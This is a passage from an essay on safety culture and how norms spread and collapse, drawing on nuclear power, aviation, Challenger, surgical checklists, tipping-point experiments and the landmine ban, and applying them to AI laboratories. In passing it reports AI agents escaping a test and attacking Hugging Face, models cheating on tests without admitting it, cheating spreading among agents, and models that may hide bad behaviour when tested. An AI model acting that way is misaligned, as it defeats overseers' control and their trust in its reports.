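Utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites with good grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also told the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at particular plants. From 1984, INPO's inspectors complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, a panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's recovery plan,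 and several top executives lost their jobs. The industry had founded INPO within nine months of the accident, but it didn't learn that INPO had real power until 1988, about nine years later.

The utilities also had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's plants, because after Three Mile Island they expected another accident at any plant to threaten them all. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so they lost little by helping a weaker company improve.

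*Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in a year, and by 2010 about 91%. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. The rise in output suggests that much of this safety paid for itself, since frequent emergency shutdowns also reduce a reactor's earnings.

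INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement in safety. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. About half of the reactors changed owners when states deregulated their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these sales, but *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in this kind of research and found much smaller effects. Because INPO covers every American plant, nobody can compare its members with similar plants outside it.

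In the oil industry, by contrast, the main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO, but insisted that self-policing was "not a substitute for government".

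### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Even with INPO and a government regulator, one American plant came close to a serious accident. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, workers repairing one of the tubes noticed their equipment shift and found that the acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the thick steel lid, probably over several years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained there. It was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

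There had been plenty of small warnings. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes acid deposits that clogged filters, coated the air coolers and piled up on the reactor's lid, where staff photographed them in 2000. The regulator's inspectors knew of some of these signs but didn't see what they meant. In 1993 the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion and concluded that someone would notice a leak before it did serious damage.

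In 2001 the NRC asked plants like this one to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until a shutdown already planned for the spring, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC's own estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted, and that even that estimate was too low. The NRC had rated the owner a "good performer" throughout the years of corrosion, and so had inspected the plant less. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A jury convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements.

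The NRC concluded that a weak safety culture was at the root of the problem. It probably was, but investigators can find a bad culture after almost any accident, and finding one beforehand is much harder. For example, a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people, reviewers surveyed its crew and judged it "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. (In the same survey, 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.)

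A specific check did work at Davis-Besse. By 2010 the engineers knew what to look for, and the NRC had made the inspection compulsory. That year it found new cracks in the tubes before they led to another hole.

### Reporting and teamwork among pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

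The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then paid for such a system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends a report, and an analyst removes anything that could identify the sender. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

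People report to NASA partly because it protects them. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A pilot who has just broken a rule therefore has a selfish reason to tell NASA, whereas a Davis-Besse employee who admitted that the inspections were inadequate would have cost the company money.

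Airlines also tried to change how crews talk to each other. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing-gear problem and the rest of the crew failed to press their concern about the fuel. In 1981 United began a course that taught captains to listen and junior crew members to speak up, though some pilots called such courses "charm school".

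Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, found that the training changed how crews behaved on ordinary flights, at least when it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But a few pilots at every airline rejected it, and remedial training did little to change that. Acceptance also slipped within several years, even with refreshers. American courses worked badly in countries where junior staff consider it disrespectful to question a superior. Crashes are too rare for the accident rate to show whether the training prevents them.

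Part of the improvement in aviation safety came from equipment. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to hit the ground. The device helps even pilots who never had crew resource management training.

### How NASA came to accept the risk to Challenger

NASA ran aviation's reporting system well, but in January 1986 it lost the shuttle Challenger and seven astronauts to a fault its engineers had known about since 1981. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings.

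The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could have survived much more, and classed the risk as acceptable. When erosion appeared again, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted. By 1985 gas was getting past the first ring on some flights, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the backup ring was enough. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people drift from their original standard in steps too small to feel like violations.

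The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was unusually cold and cold stiffens the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers attacked the evidence, which was patchy, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe, contrary to the popular explanation that they knowingly risked the crew's lives under pressure. If she is right, replacing them with more honest managers wouldn't have helped much.

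Six months before the Challenger disaster, however, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The organisation had the information, but no one in it had both the conviction and the power to stop the flights. Seventeen years of reform after Challenger did not prevent NASA from losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. NASA had treated damage from falling foam as routine for years, and investigators found much the same pattern as before.

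### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Unlike nuclear power and aviation, surgery has thousands of similar cases before and after a change. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for instance, the team confirms the patient's name and the site of the operation, and checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection. Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues studied what happened when the whole province adopted checklists.

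| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, all in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | From 11.0% to 7.0% | From 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How it was introduced | Local teams joined a study and trained staff | The province made hospitals publish how often they used it |

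Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error includes a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, but excludes a fall close to the halving Haynes and colleagues reported.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgeons ticked the boxes without changing what they did. The hospitals said they used the checklist in nearly every operation, but this was self-reported. Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that the checklist probably failed because staff didn't really use it. The hospitals in the earlier study had local leaders who wanted the project to succeed.

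Ontario also had less to gain. Its hospitals were well equipped and already took many of the precautions, unlike some in the first study, which included hospitals in Tanzania and India. The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in deaths. The share of patients who received all six of the basic precautions they tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a small change to halve the death rate.

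These explanations are compatible, and a later study from South Carolina gives some support to Leape's. Deaths after surgery fell from about 3.4% to 2.8% over three years in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with training, and didn't fall in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better than average at improving care anyway. I think the checklist probably has a modest benefit where staff take it seriously and little where they only fill it in.

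### Which of these conditions AI laboratories meet

In all these fields, safety culture mostly spread precautions that people already knew would work. Engineers knew how to replace a cracked tube, and surgeons knew that antibiotics prevent infections. The difficulty was getting everybody to take these precautions every time. AI laboratories have some such precautions, including isolating test systems from the internet, limiting the passwords an agent can use and protecting model files from theft. The escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that laboratories could apply them better. But nobody has a proven method of aligning a very capable system, so a good safety culture has no such method to spread.

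It is also harder to show that a precaution works for AI. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no such number makes sense for alignment yet, because researchers lack accident statistics and clearly defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing. A capable model might also hide bad behaviour during a test, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aircraft part.

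Research norms could at least make the evidence more trustworthy. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie did all the coding, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such outside checks could be as high as 28%. These checks matter because they can correct a field's view of its own methods. Surgeons, for example, would think much better of checklists if nobody had studied their use in Ontario. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would make safety claims easier for outsiders to check but would not certify that any system is safe.

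AI laboratories have many small failures to learn from. Developers can run the same test thousands of times, which no reactor operator can do, and the cheating rates from Gray Swan and AISI come from such tests. But the aviation industry learns from people who admit their mistakes, and most of the models that AISI caught cheating did not admit it. The most dangerous systems may also produce no near misses.

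Human staff can report problems too, if their employers let them. Until May 2024 OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the policy after journalists exposed it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. That September, California passed a law that protects whistleblowers at the largest developers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law is a step towards aviation's system, but it covers only serious incidents and gives companies no immunity for reporting minor ones.

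There are also early signs of peer review. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. The tests didn't cover how each company trains its staff or handles warnings, which is most of what INPO's inspectors look at. In July 2025, safety researchers at both companies publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published one the following month. Peer pressure may have led xAI to publish the report, but it hasn't clearly made xAI's models safer, since Grok 4.7 did badly in Gray Swan's tests more than a year later.

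Most of the pressures behind INPO are missing in AI. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a rival's accident could be good for business. They guard their methods closely, and cooperating on safety could expose them to claims that they were breaking competition law. The oil spill commission worried that secrecy and competition law would weaken an INPO for oil. American AI developers don't need a licence to train a model, so no regulator can take one away. A disaster that threatened the whole industry might change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but the damage might not be contained as that meltdown mostly was.

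Someone also needs the authority to stop work. The US Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which separates the officers responsible for cost and schedule from those who approve designs and those who enforce the safety rules. By 2011 no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board some of this authority, the power to delay releases. But that power doesn't stop tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

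Vaughan's account suggests that formal authority isn't enough if standards drift. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, about two months after raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment. The company may well have been right that the risk was acceptable. But the shuttle engineers also recorded and analysed each anomaly and concluded that the next flight was safe. An outsider reading their reports in 1985 would have struggled to tell whether they were judging carefully or letting their standards drift.

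## How fast norms spread and what makes them collapse

NASA's standards slipped over several years. Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist almost at once, but may not have changed much else. Social scientists have looked for patterns in how quickly norms spread and how they fail. Speed matters for AI because a norm against building dangerous systems has to take hold before somebody builds one.

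### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

Many political scientists use the three-stage "life cycle" of norms that Finnemore and Sikkink set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments that a widely accepted practice is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

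During the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have. They want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and they may join even if nobody at home is asking them to. During internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few people now debate whether women should vote. Professional training helps at this stage because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do the work.

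The cascade begins at a tipping point, when enough of a group has adopted a new norm that it spreads to the rest without further effort. Finnemore and Sikkink put that point at roughly a third of the world's states. Women's suffrage took from 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York, until 1930 to reach 20 countries, about a third of those that existed. Another 48 followed in the next 20 years. A forecast made in 1925 from the pace of adoption until then would have badly underestimated this growth.

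But the one-third figure comes mostly from norms that succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can say in advance where a tipping point lies. The campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point, even though it involved many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes.

Which countries join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. By that definition, the United States and China are critical for any norm on frontier AI. If a hundred other governments signed a ban but these two didn't, people wouldn't be much safer.

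Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. Campaigners against landmines can show both with a photograph of a child who has stepped on one, but campaigners against advanced AI have to explain a long chain of events that mostly hasn't happened.

### Why one person can stop a cascade

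Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains why cascades are so hard to predict. In his example, 100 people in a square might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the next. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

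If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

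> r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Small differences matter even when there are no obvious gaps. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are) is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because a few more people have very low thresholds.

A group's average enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. If each of a hundred people will join only after someone else has, nobody will ever join. AI developers who all say they would slow down if their rivals did might be in the same position.

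Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individual behaviour, small changes in a group's make-up mattered less. Presumably someone occasionally acts before their threshold is met, which can keep a behaviour spreading where it would otherwise stop.

### Groups that tipped and groups that got stuck

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for a tipping point in the laboratory. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

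The experimenters then added people who always used a different name. When this committed minority made up 21% of the group or less, it failed, and on average only 6% of the others used the new name at the end. When it made up 25% or more, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and the threshold in their own model depends on how far back people remember. Ten groups is also a small sample. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game played by groups of language models. Committed minorities could overturn conventions there too, but the share they needed varied a lot between models.

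Players in a naming game don't care which name wins. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups in which everyone eventually had a reason to want change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, paired players chose blue or green and paid a penalty if they chose differently. The penalty was largest for people who left the majority early. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, the players' payoffs changed to favor green, until all would have been better off if the group had switched.

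Andreoni and colleagues calculated each group's tipping threshold, the share of members that had to abandon blue before the rest had an incentive to follow. Each version of the experiment had six groups.

| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Bigger reward for green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for mismatches | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
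| Poll of which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 |

In the baseline condition, every group kept a norm that all its members had a reason to drop. When players could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the costs of a messy transition. Getting news quickly also helped little, perhaps because would-be leaders saw at once that nobody was following them. Most people who switched early earned less than members of a group that stayed on blue throughout, even when their own group did switch.

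### Giving up something profitable

In both experiments, people wanted to match one another, so a norm became more attractive as it spread. But an AI developer deciding whether to stop may be more tempted to continue as more of its rivals stop, because it can take their customers.

The formula that Andreoni and colleagues use makes the difference clearer:

> tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of switching ÷ largest penalty for not matching)

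In the experiment, the benefit was always positive once players came to prefer green, so the threshold was below 50%. For a company that would lose money by obeying a new norm, the benefit is negative, a case the experiment didn't test. If the formula still holds, the threshold rises to 75% when the loss is half the penalty. When the loss equals the penalty, the company obeys only if everyone else does, and when the loss is larger, it never obeys. Disapproval alone is therefore unlikely to stop a company with a lot of money at stake. Whoever wants it to stop has to make it lose more money by continuing or less by stopping.

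The two situations also differ in what counts as success. Centola and colleagues counted a convention as overturned when more than half of the uncommitted people had switched, and in some successful groups more than a quarter of them never did. That is enough when a group is choosing a name for a face, but a norm against building dangerous AI would have to bind practically everyone able to build it.

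### Foot-binding and the slave trade

Foot-binding is the most hopeful historical case. For about a thousand years, Chinese parents broke and bound their daughters' feet to keep them small. Gerry Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that they did so because they expected families with eligible sons to reject a bride with natural feet. Any family that stopped alone would have spoiled its daughter's marriage prospects, even if every other family privately wanted to stop too.

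From the 1870s, reformers in local Chinese associations pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. The promise about sons guaranteed that the daughters would have some men to marry. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell only from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899, but it was practically zero by 1919.

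The pledges probably weren't the only reason footbinding declined. The imperial government condemned the practice in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates, 2017) argues that binding kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that factory-made cloth removed the reason for it. Footbinding also lasted much longer in some remote areas. But such a fast change after a thousand years fits the idea that many families were waiting for one another to stop.

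Some campaigners hope that a conditional pledge could work for AI researchers, who may also be waiting for one another. But bound feet were useful to a family mainly because other families expected them, whereas a powerful AI system is useful to its owner whatever anyone else thinks.

The Atlantic slave trade is a closer match in that it made money. British abolitionists formed their national committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade 20 years later. Even so, about a quarter of all the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic made the crossing after the British ban, and the last voyages to Cuba took place in the 1860s. Conviction was enough to make Britain give up its own trade, but stopping other countries took warships. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income every year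 for sixty years. Ending the trade took about eighty years from the committee's founding, even with the world's strongest navy enforcing the norm.

### What people think in private

One reason norms change suddenly is that people hide their opinions, so a norm can survive after most of them have stopped believing in it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is hard to know whether a norm reflects what people think.

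Sometimes telling people what others privately think is enough to change their behavior. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. The great majority privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The experimenters told half of them the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have had an interview for a job outside the home.

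The poll in the blue and green experiment worked for a slightly different reason. It mostly led everyone to expect change at the same moment. Players already knew how preferences were changing, so the poll revealed little about what the others wanted.

If most researchers at the leading AI companies want to slow down, a credible survey showing this might have a similar effect. But publicity helps whichever side has been hiding its views. Some geneticists privately favour a looser norm on editing embryos, and a survey revealing how many do could weaken the current one.

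Publicity can also backfire by drawing attention to bad behaviour. *Social norm change*, which introduces a collection of research, mentions studies in which attempts to shift norms had the opposite effect. In an older study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested signs at the Petrified Forest in Arizona, where visitors kept taking the fossil wood. People stole about 8% of the marked pieces when a sign stressed how many past visitors had taken some, but less than 2% when a sign simply asked them not to take any.

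### The rise of the landmine ban

Anti-personnel landmines are the best recent example of how an abstention norm forms and weakens. Anyone who steps on one can set it off, including farmers and children decades after a war. In the early 1990s, nearly every army considered them ordinary equipment.

Six charities and campaign groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. UN talks went slowly because every government had to agree, including those that used the most mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 governments in Ottawa by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). By May 1997 about 60 states supported the ban, close to a third of all countries. Britain and France, which both made mines, began supporting it in mid-1997. In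 December, 122 countries signed the ban.

The landmine treaty survived even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Margarita Petrova argues that a norm can take off partly because great powers oppose it, when campaigners and smaller states organise the effort. Because the treaty didn't need American or Russian agreement, it could also be simple. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines under any circumstances, and it allows no reservations.

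By 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines. The norm also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. The United States insisted it needed mines in Korea, but according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), it made no new ones, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. Finnemore and Sikkink saw the American excuses about Korea as evidence for the norm, since a government that felt no pressure wouldn't have needed to explain itself.

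### The withdrawals

Russia, which had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine after 2022. In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) dates the formal notices of withdrawal to 27 June for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 July for Finland and 20 August for Poland. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so all five countries, each of which borders Russia, were out by 20 February 2026.

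At least 22 other members and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, but it made no difference. Finland, Lithuania and Poland then planned to make new mines. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, scrapped the limits on where American forces could use mines.

The treaty doesn't let a country withdraw in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the campaign's annual survey found Ukraine using mines, along with Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

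Saying that the norm has collapsed would be an exaggeration. By November 2026 the treaty still had 162 members, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands had recently joined. Norway stayed, although it also borders Russia. The 6,929 deaths and injuries recorded in 2025 were the most in five years, but half of them occurred in Myanmar and Syria, and the five withdrawals contributed little or nothing to the total.

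Still, the pattern of withdrawals is discouraging. Most members gave up little by accepting the mine ban, because they had no enemy likely to invade. When five members decided that they might need mines to survive, the 25-year-old norm delayed them by only six months. Governments that see advanced AI as essential to their security could leave a ban on building it for the same reason, even if no neighbour had been invaded.

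### When a breach spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle has no stage in which a norm dies, and later scholars have tried to add one. *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) describes a cascade in reverse, in which one country breaks the norm and goes unpunished, and others conclude that they can break it too.

The cheating that spread among AI agents in Vaid's experiments followed a similar pattern. A reviewer's rejection lowered the cheating rate only to about that of agents that had seen no cheating, so punishing a breach stopped it from spreading but didn't strengthen the norm.

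How an offender defends a violation also affects whether the norm survives. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2020), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish between disputes about how a norm applies and disputes about whether it is right. They argue that disputes over application can strengthen a norm, because everyone involved still accepts it and the dispute clarifies its meaning. Open attacks on its validity are more likely to weaken it. He Jiankui's experiment fits the first claim, since almost nobody defended him and China tightened its law.

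The landmine case is harder to classify. Ukraine broke the rules while staying in the treaty, and the other members responded by stating more firmly that the ban applies in wartime. The five countries that withdrew followed the rules exactly, but signaled that a country next to Russia shouldn't be bound by such a ban at all. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), an editor of the campaign's survey accepted that the withdrawals were legal but called them "a retreat from the norms". I suspect the withdrawals will do more damage than Ukraine's violation, because other governments can copy them without embarrassment.

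The limits on submarine warfare may have collapsed faster than any other norm on record. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. On the first day of Britain's war in September 1939, a German submarine torpedoed a British passenger liner without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese merchant ships without warning. Yet Germany and Britain never used poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the same war.

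Jeffrey Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, compared these cases and found that the clarity and age of the rules didn't explain the difference well. The habits of each military organisation explained more. The German navy had prepared to attack merchant shipping, while few generals had ever wanted to fight with gas, though fear of retaliation also helped prevent its use. If Legro is right, an AI company's everyday habits predict what it will do under pressure better than the commitments it has signed.

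### The time available for AI

How long a norm takes to spread depends on the start and end dates one chooses, but cases differ so much that the choice hardly matters.

| Norm | Period | Length | Same length from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American funding ban on mirror life | First warning to official rule, 2024–2026 | 19 months | Mid-2028 |
| Landmine treaty | Campaign launch to signing, 1992–1997 | 5 years | Early 2032 |
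| End of foot-binding in Tinghsien | Near-universal to practically zero, 1899–1919 | 20 years | 2046 |
| Nuclear taboo | First use to belief among many senior American officials, 1945 to mid-1960s | About 20 years | About 2046 |
| End of the Atlantic slave trade | First national committee to last voyages, 1787–1860s | About 80 years | About 2106 |
| Women's suffrage | First convention to 20 countries, 1848–1930 | 82 years | 2108 |

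The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published the same month by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work.

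If the AI Futures Project is right, a campaign that started now, in December 2026, would finish too late even if it moved as fast as the one on mirror life. If Erdil is right, there is time for a treaty like the one on landmines, but not for a change on the scale of ending foot-binding. Campaigning had already begun, however, by March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. A campaign that started then and moved as fast as the one for the landmine ban would produce a treaty in the spring of 2028.

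The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no major slowdown, so a partial norm that delayed the most dangerous systems by two years would also give a stronger norm two more years to form. But the norms in the table that spread fast had advantages that a norm on AI would lack. Scientists working towards mirror life gave up a distant goal, and most of the countries that signed the landmine treaty gave up a weapon they didn't expect to need. The norm that forced people to abandon a large and profitable business took about eighty years, even with the British navy enforcing it.

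## Promises made by AI companies and researchers, and how they lasted

Since 2018, AI researchers and companies have adopted several norms of their own, and most have come under pressure. These norms are the most direct evidence of how long a norm lasts in this field, although they are few and nearly all were voluntary.

### GPT-2 and the NeurIPS impact statements

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and releasing a version 8% of the size instead. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", putting out larger versions one at a time while selected research institutions studied the full model.

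*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the GPT-2 versions already available, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Waiting did OpenAI little harm, since GPT-2 wasn't a product, but it couldn't make anyone else wait. Some of the other groups also chose a staged release, so the norm spread a little. Since then OpenAI has kept the weights of most of its larger models private, but it sells access to them, so it's hard to tell how much of this is caution.

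In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to state their work's broader impact, including "both positive and negative outcomes". The organisers gave little guidance, and many authors were unsure how reviewers would judge the statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) analysed 300 of them. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, but also about efficiency and robustness, which are closer to selling points than to effects on society. They differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathered all 1,898 statements so that researchers could compare them by subject, region and type of employer.

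The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the authors have discussed possible harms, and authors may answer no. A conference has power over researchers because it can reject their papers. But NeurIPS had announced that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, so authors, like Ontario's surgeons, could meet the requirement without changing what they did.

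### Google's ban on weapons work

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. One passage, "AI applications we will not pursue", ruled out weapons, technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in the Jersey Evening Post, 2025), and technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

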